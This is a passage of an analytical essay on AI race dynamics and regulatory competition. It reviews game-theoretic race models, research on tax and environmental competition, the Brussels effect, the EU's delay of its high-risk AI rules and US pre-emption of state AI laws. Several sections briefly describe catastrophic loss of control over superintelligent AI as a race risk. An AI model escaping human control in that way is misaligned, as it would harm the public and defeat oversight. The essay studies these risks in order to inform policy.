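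A difference in size can remove the dilemma by making it worthwhile for one country to regulate alone. Suppose one country hosts most developers, so that its rules give both countries a benefit of 7, while the other country's rules give both only 1. The large country gets 1 by regulating alone, rather than 0 if neither regulates, and the small one gets 9 by staying lax. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a member with a large enough stake may provide a shared benefit by itself while small members contribute little. But a large host country also has more industry to lose, and if its c and d grew in proportion to its benefit, it would face the dilemma again.

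### Published models of developers

Many formal models of AI competition are about how fast companies or research teams will build, rather than how strictly governments will regulate. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works rather than causing a disaster. Enmity measures how much teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

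If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. The number of teams is n, enmity is e, and μ is high when capability matters more than taking risks. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. These inputs are arbitrary, so the percentages are not predictions about real companies, but they show how much the risk depends on enmity and the number of teams.

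In this example, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 per cent if the two teams with maximum enmity learn each other's capability, because teams that discover they are closely matched give up safety to get ahead.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that transparency usually helps. It models two firms that can each stop developing and can observe whether the other has stopped. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if its rival does. If each sees the other's decision immediately, both stop before a certain point. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until a disaster happens. The two papers disagree partly because they study different information. Learning that a rival is close behind can make a team reckless, whereas seeing a rival stop makes it safer to stop too. Even in the newer model, faster information can backfire when firms trust each other only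 moderately, because each may wait for the other to stop first.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's 2019 paper *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, also models companies. It defines a collective-action problem broadly enough to include both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, since distrust can keep companies from cooperating in either. Cooperation becomes more likely when companies trust each other more, gain more from cooperating, lose less if they cooperate alone, gain less by exploiting others, and suffer more if nobody cooperates. Reducing d in the two-country model helps in two of these ways, because a country then loses less by being strict alone and gains less by being lax alone.

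Askell and her co-authors argue that drug companies don't race each other to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for them. A government can change the incentives of every company in its territory by fining the careless ones. No authority can do this to the governments of the United States and China, which is the main reason to be cautious about applying models of firms to states. However, a government has more reason than a company to care about harm to the public, which should make restraint easier.

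### Whether the danger of AI makes states cooperate

Several newer papers do have states as players, and they disagree about whether a large enough danger would stop a race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that it would. In its account, a state has a reason to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, only if it expects winning to bring a decisive military advantage. But if AI could bring that advantage, the race would also be more dangerous. A rival with nuclear weapons might attack data centres before the project was finished, and losing control of a system able to defeat great powers would be disastrous. The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

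Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country treats its neighbour's choice as fixed. But a country that expects its neighbour to copy it should be strict, because it gets 2 if it is strict and 0 if it is lax.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result. In its model, players deploy early no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. This could happen if a state is convinced that its rival will build the dangerous system anyway. The state would face the same catastrophe whether or not it stopped, so a worse catastrophe would give it no extra reason to stop. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether one state's restraint would reduce the risk, either directly or by persuading its rival to hold back too.

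*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough compared with losing the race, both pause. If they fear losing more, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, they may pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the other state races to catch up. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. It nonetheless concedes that the conditions for a stable pause currently look limited.

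Fudenberg and Koh found a similar pattern for firms in a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as their technology gets further ahead of safety research. The firms race if the danger is low, the leader waits for safety research to catch up if it is high, and either can happen at intermediate levels. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China.

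Such models apply better to a moratorium than to everyday regulation, because a country could lose a great deal by pausing while its rival kept going, but not by requiring companies to report incidents. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which models users, AI companies and regulators, comes closer to everyday regulation, but it leaves out companies that relocate and says that competition between regulatory blocs still needs modelling.

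### Koonin: governments can't control the frontier

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, doubts that states could solve the problem even if they wanted to. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in areas such as hiring and medicine, but thinks they can do little to restrain the development of more capable models.

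His main reason is that nobody could check whether countries were complying. Nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and rare materials that inspectors can find, whereas AI requires software, published methods and commercially available chips. He also expects states to break any agreement that becomes burdensome, as many did with climate targets, and to do so more readily with AI because it brings military power. Finally, the benefits of AI, from cancer diagnosis to weather forecasting, reach so many people that no government could hold back development for long.

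In terms of the two-country model, Koonin thinks strict rules in one country produce little safety, because others will build the same systems. He also thinks c and d are large and, where safety depends on everyone, that p is too low for trust. If he is right about all of this, staying lax is sensible.

Koonin's evidence that AI development is hard to verify is weaker for frontier models than for smaller ones. He points out that training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers looks from outside like weather forecasting, and he suggests that a bedroom can serve as a laboratory. But frontier models are much larger, and nobody could train one in a bedroom. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be difficult to hide, because rivals could monitor its energy use, buildings, suppliers and researchers. Verification would still be difficult, because finding a data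 centre doesn't reveal what its owner is training there or how carefully. It also gets harder over time, as smaller developers learn to reproduce what only the largest could do before. Limits on frontier models may therefore only delay the dangers.

Koonin adds that a developer who disliked its supervisor could relocate, spread its work across countries or publish its models openly. The leading companies look unlikely to relocate, for the reasons Redwood Research gave. Publishing a model would be easier, but the company would be giving away its main product.

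Koonin's own recommendations go further than his argument might suggest. He would require developers in the United States to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body, and he sees merit in a supervisor with "the ability to require mitigations before problems become public crises". These rules would regulate development, though mildly. They are consistent with the rest of his paper if they cost little and drive away little business, because b can then exceed c + d even when b is small. His case against a worldwide limit on training is much stronger than his case against national rules like these.

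### Leicht: the United States doesn't need anyone's permission

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that advocates of international rules have misdiagnosed the problem. He says they look for a clever agreement to satisfy everyone's interests, when the most important country, the United States, has little interest in any agreement. As the main host country for AI companies, the United States could use its own state or federal institutions to change how they develop or release AI on most issues.

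This resembles the case of the large country that gains by regulating alone. If the American government thought the safety benefit at home was greater than c + d, it wouldn't need to wait for other countries. On this view, it has held back because it sees too little benefit, so the obstacle is a lack of will rather than a lack of coordination.

Leicht's point is convincing for harm that American models cause directly. A federal law requiring secure conditions for dangerous tests would have made the attack on Hugging Face less likely, whatever China did. But American rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, so they would only partly reduce dangers that any frontier developer could create. And if strict rules helped Chinese rivals, d might be large even though American developers are practically captive. His argument therefore explains the lack of a rule on secure testing better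 than the lack of a limit on training.

Leicht also gives a reason to doubt that governments calculate as the models assume. When the AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three tiers with different access to American chips, he expected India and the European Union to fight hard over their treatment. Their muted response persuaded him that their diplomats hadn't grasped how much AI would matter. The diplomats may instead have expected Trump to drop the rule, as he did four months later. Leicht's second example is the EU's AI law, which nearly failed when politicians began to see AI as a matter of economic strategy rather than consumer protection. If governments keep changing their estimates of b, c and d, an agreement that suits them all today may no longer suit any of them by the time they sign it.

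### Abiri: looser rules don't buy a lasting lead

Koonin thinks strict rules achieve too little, while Abiri thinks lax rules do. Abiri asks whether giving up safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", gets a country what it wants, not whether countries should cooperate.

Abiri rejects three assumptions needed to justify the sacrifice: that it produces a durable lead, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that the extra speed makes the country more secure. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a lead doesn't last. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. A country without safeguards exposes itself to cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems it can't control.

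In the two-country model, these claims mean that d is small or temporary, c is lower than companies say, and b is high. If b is greater than c + d, there is no prisoner's dilemma, and each country should regulate regardless of what the other does. Abiri's argument describes something closer to a shared mistake than to the trap his title suggests, which resembles mutually assured destruction. He thinks the mistake persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. Better evidence can correct it, and a country can act on that evidence without waiting for a treaty.

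His evidence about the shrinking gap suggests that a country gains little by racing ahead, because its rival soon catches up, but also that a country that slows down could soon fall behind. Roussel and colleagues find that the pressure to race is strongest when rivals are nearly level. Even a short lead might be valuable, because a government that gets a model like Claude Mythos a few months before its rivals can use that time to repair its own networks or attack theirs.

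The claim that regulation costs little is more plausible for some rules than for others. Much of the research Abiri relies on concerns environmental regulation, where a strict standard can create demand for a cleaner product. A safety test for AI might similarly make customers more willing to trust a model. But a cap on training compute would bring no similar benefit to a developer whose main advantage is a bigger model.

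Even if Abiri is right, countries could still be stuck with lax rules because they believe he is wrong. Suppose b is 5 and c is 4, and no business would actually move. A country would gain 1 by adopting strict rules alone. But if its government believes it would also lose business worth 2, it expects to lose 1 overall and stays lax. If its neighbour makes the same mistake, neither country tries strict rules, so neither finds out that the business would have stayed.

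## Whether countries do compete by weakening their rules

Governments may be wrong to fear losing business, and economists have spent decades testing similar fears in older fields. In a race to the bottom, businesses move towards looser rules, or seem likely to, and governments loosen their own rules to attract or keep them. Either can happen without the other. Factories may move while every government keeps its laws, and a government may weaken a law to keep businesses that had no plans to leave.

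### Corporate tax

Corporate tax comes closest to the predicted race to the bottom. *The New Face of Corporate Tax Competition* (Ducept, Godar and Parrinello, 2025) describes 295 tax reforms that EU governments made between 2014 and 2022. Nearly 60 per cent cut taxes on companies. The average headline rate fell from 23 to 21 per cent, and the share of profits that multinationals paid in tax fell from 20.8 to 18.1 per cent.

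Countries with high taxes were the most likely to cut them. For each percentage point that its headline rate was above the average elsewhere in the EU, a country was 15 per cent more likely to make a cut. Competition would produce this pattern, but a country with a high rate also has more room to cut it for other reasons. The effective rate fell by 2.7 percentage points, and the reforms account for only about 1.5 of those points.

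Other research supports the conclusion that governments compete. Heimberger (2021), in *Corporate tax competition*, combined 604 estimates from 33 studies and found that they do, although the results varied with the statistical method. Among rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s, a government typically cut its corporate tax rate by about 7 percentage points when the others cut theirs by 10.

Tax competition is strong because companies can move their profits without moving their business. A multinational can let a subsidiary in a low-tax country own its patents and charge the other subsidiaries for using them. Heckemeyer and Overesch (2013) reviewed 25 studies and estimated that a subsidiary reports about 8 per cent less profit when its tax rate rises by 10 percentage points relative to rates elsewhere. *The Hidden Role of Tax Base Reforms* (Ducept and Godar, 2025) cites an estimate that multinationals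 shift about 37 per cent of their foreign profits to tax havens.

Even so, most countries tax companies. Countries with large markets can set higher rates because companies want to be near their customers. *Does trade liberalization trigger tax competition?* (Exbrayat, 2016) found this pattern in up to 26 rich countries between 1982 and 2006.

In 2021 nearly 140 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinationals. The deal lets participating countries collect the tax that a non-participant does not charge, so a tax haven gains less by staying out. But in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main enforcement mechanisms. Ducept and colleagues also expect governments to compete harder through the tax credits and exemptions that the deal still allows. Countries with a common rule on AI testing might similarly start competing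 on subsidies or copyright.

### Pollution havens and the California effect

A pollution haven is a country that attracts dirty industries with weak environmental rules. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor looked for evidence of this in data on 130 American manufacturing industries and their trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, regulation explained about 10 per cent of the growth in trade. The study covers only one decade and two neighbouring countries, and because it measures trade, it doesn't show how many factories moved.

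Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the wider evidence in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017). They concluded that strict environmental rules do a small amount of harm to trade, jobs and investment, mainly in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily. Transport costs, skilled workers and nearby customers usually matter more than these rules when a company chooses a location. They also found that environmental rules encourage cleaner inventions, which supports Abiri's claim that regulation can stimulate innovation. But they found that the gains don't usually cover the regulated companies' costs.

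Evidence that governments race each other to weaken environmental protection is harder to find. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), David Konisky studied how strictly American states enforced federal pollution laws between 1985 and 2000. States did respond to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment, but they responded when it was stricter as well as when it was looser, which doesn't fit a simple race to the bottom.

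Sometimes trade makes rules stricter. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after California's limits on car exhaust. Carmakers wanted to sell in the largest American state, so they developed cleaner cars. Once they had paid for the technology, they had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere, and other states adopted California's standards.

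Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer tested whether this happens between countries in *Does the "California Effect" Operate across Borders?* (2012). Developing countries that exported more vehicles and parts to places with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards at home. This is a correlation, and other differences between the countries may explain it. California's influence also depends on federal permission to set its own standards, which Congress and President Trump withdrew for its newest vehicle rules in June 2025.

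### Which parts of AI can move

Three features explain the difference between tax and car exhaust rules. First, companies can move profits on paper, but carmakers can't move their customers out of California. Second, a tax on profits applies where a company reports them, while an exhaust standard applies wherever the company sells the car. Third, companies will bear more costs to stay in a large market than in a small one. In AI, these features differ between staff, training, data centres and sales.

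Researchers can move, and many already have. MacroPolo, a former American think tank, estimated in its *Global AI Talent Tracker* that 42 per cent of leading AI researchers worked in the United States in 2022, while only 18 per cent had taken their first degree there. But those who moved went to a country with good universities and high pay, and visa rules probably influenced them more than AI rules did. Researchers also tend to stay near colleagues and employers, so one company would find it hard to move a whole research community.

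Training is easier to move than the people who design it. A developer can rent chips in another country and control the training run from its existing office, so a rule that applies only to local training is easy to avoid. But few places have enough chips for a frontier model, and American export controls cover most of those chips. The EU also applies some of its rules about training to developers that sell there. For example, a developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model.

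A company can choose among many sites before it builds a data centre but can't move the building afterwards. Governments compete for these projects, mainly with tax breaks. In 2025 the research group Good Jobs First found that at least ten American states were each giving up more than $100 million a year in tax revenue to attract data centres. This is good evidence of competition over AI infrastructure, but a state can offer tax breaks without weakening its rules on AI safety.

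Sales are the least mobile, because customers stay where they are. Some customers can still evade a local rule. When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found a rise in the use of tools that hide a user's location (*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*). Companies can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download. But a business that openly pays for a frontier model is much easier to regulate, so a government has less reason to fear losing AI sales than losing training.

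### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that the EU can regulate companies worldwide without a treaty if five conditions hold. The EU needs a large market, officials able to enforce its rules, and the will to set strict ones. The rules also have to cover something that can't easily leave the EU, such as sales to European consumers. And making separate versions of a product must cost a company more than following EU rules everywhere. Bradford calls it a de facto Brussels effect when companies voluntarily follow EU rules worldwide, and a de jure effect when other governments copy the law.

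Companies can make separate versions of some products more cheaply than others. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple put USB-C ports on iPhones everywhere. But when the EU required Apple to allow rival app stores in 2024, it initially allowed them only in the EU. Changing a phone's software by country costs much less than making two phones. Companies can also limit a law's reach by changing their users' contracts. Shortly before the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish subsidiary's terms to American terms, which put them beyond much of that law.

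AI models are expensive to train but fairly cheap to adapt. A developer is unlikely to train two frontier models just to satisfy two governments, so one government's rules about training data or testing before release could affect customers everywhere. Rules about labels, age checks or particular features need not affect customers elsewhere, because the company can change those for each country. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected only parts of the EU's AI law to have both a de facto effect, where companies follow EU rules abroad, and a de jure effect, where other governments adopt similar rules.

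Wilkinson and colleagues judged in March 2026 that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". They argue that Europe has few frontier companies and makes few chips, so critics can dismiss its rules as coming from a place with little at stake. Governments that might have copied the EU have turned away from binding rules or sought closer relations with the United States or China. American technology and investment attract those governments more than European law does.

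Their judgement is stronger on governments than on companies. Like the EU's, South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on high-impact systems. But its maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), well below the EU's.

The evidence is more mixed for companies. Most major AI companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and their safety work on a model sold worldwide can benefit customers outside Europe. But the code is based partly on the companies' own safety frameworks, so it may not have changed their behaviour much. Meta refused to sign, and several companies have launched products later in Europe than elsewhere instead of applying European rules everywhere. Enforcement has only just begun, so a larger effect is still possible.

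### Four possible outcomes

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, two legal scholars and a computer scientist, analyse AI regulation as a series of moves by governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose whether to comply with the rules or evade them. The government can then tighten enforcement or tolerate the evasion. A company that finds the result too costly can leave the market. A country may end up with no regulation, full compliance, partial evasion or company withdrawal.

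Companies play this game in many countries at once, and governments watch each other. The table shows the worldwide outcomes that Lancieri and colleagues consider possible.

| Outcome | Conditions that favour it | Example they give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple local regimes | Complying with different rules is cheap, economies of scale matter little, and governments accept some evasion | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the United States |
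| International harmonisation | Conflicting rules become so costly that governments agree to reduce the differences, often with companies' support | Rules for reviewing mergers |
| Unilateral imposition, or the Brussels effect | One powerful jurisdiction regulates early and strictly, separate versions cost too much, and other countries don't push back strongly | Apple's adoption of USB-C |
| Global fragmentation | Governments care enough about controlling AI to accept separate products and higher costs | China's controls on training data and foreign AI |

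They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on their own rules in areas such as compute and training data but cooperate where they benefit from it. *AI regulation* (2025), the academic version of the argument, describes a trade-off. If countries have different rules, companies can exploit the loosest ones, but countries that close themselves off to prevent this lose the benefits of a large shared market. Groups of countries with similar interests may therefore agree on rules among themselves.

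Lancieri and colleagues distinguish two explanations for lax rules that look alike from outside. A government may relax its rules because it fears companies will leave, or because companies have captured its regulators. The model of strict and lax countries in the previous section covers only the fear of losing business. An agreement between countries might reduce that fear, but if companies have captured several governments, the agreement could spread the companies' preferred rules, which Lancieri and colleagues consider the greatest danger.

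The framework describes possibilities without measuring how likely they are, and some of its examples are weak. It lists Google and Meta as companies that left China rather than obey its censorship laws, but China blocked Facebook in 2009. It also treats Trump's January 2025 order on AI as an invitation for companies to move to the United States, but names no company that did. It cites a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of the same shift, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

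### Whether AI rules have made anyone move

Self-driving cars provide at least one clear case. In December 2016 Uber began testing them in San Francisco without the permit that California required. When the state revoked the cars' registrations, Uber loaded them onto a truck and sent them to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had been promoting its light regulation. The cars were easy to move, and California's rule applied only within the state, so a company could escape it by testing elsewhere.

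Uber returned to California after obtaining a permit three months later. In March 2018 one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Ducey suspended Uber's tests there, and the company halted them in other cities too. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2022), whose work includes gene editing, argue that new technologies make it easier for researchers and companies to move to permissive places, but that an accident in one place can turn people against the technology elsewhere. Uber's experience fits both parts of this argument.

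Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents using other companies' models, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and dismissed much of its staff in China. American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI and on access to American technology gave it good reasons to leave. These restrictions were not safety rules, and Manus was far smaller than a frontier developer. In January 2026, after Meta agreed to buy the company, the Chinese government began reviewing whether the deal complied with China's export laws. A company that moves abroad may therefore still be subject to its home government's laws.

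Privacy law provides some evidence about investment. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital in the EU and the United States before and after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. In a 2018 working paper, they estimated that European technology ventures made about 18 per cent fewer deals a week than they would have without the law. The study covers only the first few months, and it doesn't show whether start-ups moved or whether the law's benefits were worth the lost investment.

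The EU's AI law is too recent for a similar comparison over several years. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded in the EU since the law came into force, but many of the jobs are in sales and policy, so this is weak evidence of where they would do their most advanced research.

Fears that AI companies will relocate are much more common than recorded relocations. In a 2022 survey by the German organisation appliedAI and its partners, 16 per cent of 113 European AI start-ups said they were considering stopping AI development or leaving the EU. The survey combined those two answers, and the EU's AI law was still a draft at the time. Emmanuel Macron warned in 2023 that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer invented. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, by the technology trade association ACT, predicts that capital and talent "will migrate" if the United States copies European competition rules.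 UNU's *AI governance arbitrage* says only that developers "might" move.

Brookings' *The global AI race* cites a projection that the EU law will reduce AI investment in Europe by 20 per cent over five years. That figure matches a 2021 estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the underlying cost figures, objected that the estimate applied the costs of high-risk systems to AI spending in general. The projection was also made before the law existed, so it isn't evidence of lost investment.

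For frontier AI, the fear that companies will relocate is much better documented than relocation itself. Chesterman's essay in Just Security describes the fear but gives no example of an AI company that left. The lack of documented moves is weaker evidence against relocation than it may appear, because governments have rarely tried strict rules, and companies or laboratories that never opened are hard to count.

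The fear can still affect policy. The EU's recent turn towards "competitiveness" has included postponing some AI duties. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this turn to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worry about growth. But American pressure may have mattered just as much, and giving in to a powerful ally is different from competing for business.

### The stem-cell example

Chesterman (2025), in *Why, When, and How to Regulate AI*, writes that when the United States limited stem-cell research in 2001, one of the main consequences was that its researchers fell behind those abroad. Under President George W. Bush's policy, federal money could fund research only on human embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed, but states, universities and private donors could still pay for research on new ones.

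Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how often later papers cited the founding studies of embryonic stem cell research. They compared this with citations to early studies of RNA interference, a gene-silencing method discovered at about the same time and unaffected by the policy. American research on embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. But most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered, mainly through elite universities and work with foreign partners.

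Over the whole decade, the United States didn't clearly fall behind. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted 1,847 papers published up to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34 per cent of them, about the same as their share of papers on other stem cells and RNA interference. Britain came second with 8 per cent. State governments replaced some of the missing money, providing $250 million in 2007 alone. Publications grew in the states that funded the research early and fell in the others.

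*Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that the American share of embryonic stem-cell papers rose from 22 per cent in 1998–2001 to 31 per cent in 2006–2008. The starting figure is unreliable, because scientists published only a few dozen papers in the field's first years. But *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also found no long-term decline. American scientists did lose ground in creating new cell lines, the work that the policy targeted. Chesterman's claim is therefore right about the first few years and about the creation of cell lines, but misleading about the field as a whole.

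Germany, France and Japan would have been better examples for him. Vakili and colleagues group them with seven other countries whose laws or social norms constrained embryonic stem-cell research. The ten countries produced 28 per cent of the world's papers on other stem cells from 1999 to 2010, but only 11 per cent of papers on embryonic stem cells. Public opposition may have discouraged scientists there regardless of the law. People working in the wider field in China, India and Brazil told a researcher that American reluctance had given their countries an opportunity.

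A limit on federal research funding would matter even less for frontier AI than it did for stem cells, because AI developers pay for most of their own work. A national ban on training models above a certain size would be more like the laws that restricted stem-cell research itself. Companies might well move that training abroad if they could get the chips out and another country allowed it.

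## Wait-and-see policymaking: the reasoning and the record

No major government has capped the size of the models that companies may train. Fear of losing business may be one reason, but officials also argue that AI is changing too fast for anyone to write good rules yet. Wait-and-see policymaking means putting off binding rules until a technology's effects are clearer. It can be sensible, but a government that has no intention of regulating can give the same explanation. What a government does while it waits helps show whether it intends to regulate.

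### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who taught technology policy at Aston University, argued that a government can easily change the course of a new technology but doesn't know enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are obvious, companies have built factories and people have arranged their lives around the technology, so control is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentioned a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Parliament could easily have restricted cars then, but by the time anyone understood smog and traffic deaths, whole cities depended on cars.

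Because governments will often be wrong about a new technology, he advised them to choose policies whose failures show up quickly and are easy to correct, rather than regulate everything early. A government that followed this advice on AI might, for example, require companies to report accidents and avoid letting every hospital depend on one company's model.

### When waiting pays

A hypothetical example shows when it is worth waiting. A new technology has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, and regulating it now would cost society 10 units and prevent any harm. If the government waits and the technology proves safe, there is no cost. If it proves dangerous, society suffers 5 units of harm before the government reacts, and then also bears the cost of late regulation.

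| Price of late regulation | Average cost of regulating now | Average cost of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 10 | 0.3 × (5 + 15) = 6 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.3 × (5 + 40) = 13.5 |

Waiting is cheaper as long as late regulation costs less than about 28. But if the chance of danger were 60 per cent, waiting would cost 12 on average even with the cheaper late regulation.

The example assumes that the government will learn by waiting whether the technology is dangerous, and that late rules will still work. Either assumption can fail. Suppose that in half the cases where the technology is dangerous, the warning comes too late or the rules no longer help, and society suffers harm of 100. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.3 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100) = 18. Rules could easily come too late for AI, because a company that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

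But the example also assumes that early rules work, which favours acting now. If early rules had only an even chance of preventing the danger, the government might pay 10 and still have to regulate again later. With late regulation at 40, acting now would cost 10 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 45 = 16.75 on average, compared with 13.5 for waiting. Early rules do sometimes miss technologies that later become important. The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft contained no rules for general-purpose models, so EU lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations.

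A government can also adopt an inexpensive reporting rule while it waits. If the rule costs 1 and reveals the danger before it does any harm, when full regulation still costs 20 instead of 40, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7. This is lower than for regulating fully now or simply waiting. A government that sincerely wants to learn more before it regulates therefore has a good reason to adopt reporting rules early.

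The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that uncertainty is a reason to put off irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley for a dam. Laws can be hard to repeal, but a legislature can amend a bad one, as the EU did in 2026. Opponents of AI regulation still tend to treat passing a law as the irreversible step.

### The European Union delays part of its law

The EU's AI law took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, insurance pricing and remote biometric identification, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley says an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a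 trade association for leasing companies.

Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that companies were worried because they lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply. The law requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, for instance, and a standard would tell a company how to measure accuracy. The European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for writing these standards. This is a reasonable ground for delay, but it isn't the one Collingridge described, because European governments already thought that biased recruitment software was harmful enough to regulate and were waiting for guidance on how to comply with the law.

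The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once it had confirmed that the standards were ready, or on the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. The adopted law keeps only the dates. Companies therefore know when they must comply, but the standards could be late again, and lawmakers would then face the same pressure for another delay.

The change had other causes besides missing standards. An overview on the legal website Mondaq describes increasing pressure from businesses and lobby groups to pause the law. AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable*, a newsletter article, traces the change to reports on European competitiveness by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. The AI amendments also belong to a much larger programme, which uncertainty about AI can't explain. The Commission has proposed ten packages to simplify EU law since February 2025, on subjects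 including farming, chemicals and cars, according to EEAS's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*.

The European Parliament approved the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that they also ban AI systems that create fake nude images of people without their consent, after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. Lawmakers were evidently still willing to add a rule quickly when the harm was obvious and few companies would defend the product.

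The Omnibus is weak evidence that Europe has given up on regulating frontier developers, because the high-risk rules mostly concern how organisations use AI. The duties on developers of general-purpose models stayed in place, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on schedule in August. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, met senior officials outside Brussels to prepare her annual speech. Satariano and Kang report in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* that some talked about how Europe could profit from AI and others about its dangers. In the speech, she said she would invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support a slower pace of development.

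### Washington against the states

The US Congress has not passed a general AI law, and the Trump administration has put much of its effort into stopping the states from passing their own. After the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, supporters tried and failed to add a ban to the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025.

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order, directs the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary must list state laws that are "onerous", and states with such laws can lose some federal broadband money. The order also directs two federal agencies to consider rules or policy statements that would override state law. It can't cancel a state law by itself, because that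 takes Congress or a court.

Trump argues in the order that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups. He says some state laws might force models to give false answers in order to avoid unequal effects on different groups, and some regulate companies beyond the state's borders. He also writes that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". He describes the present as the "earliest days of this technological revolution", but he concludes that companies should be free to win the race and doesn't ask for a pause in lawmaking while officials study the risks.

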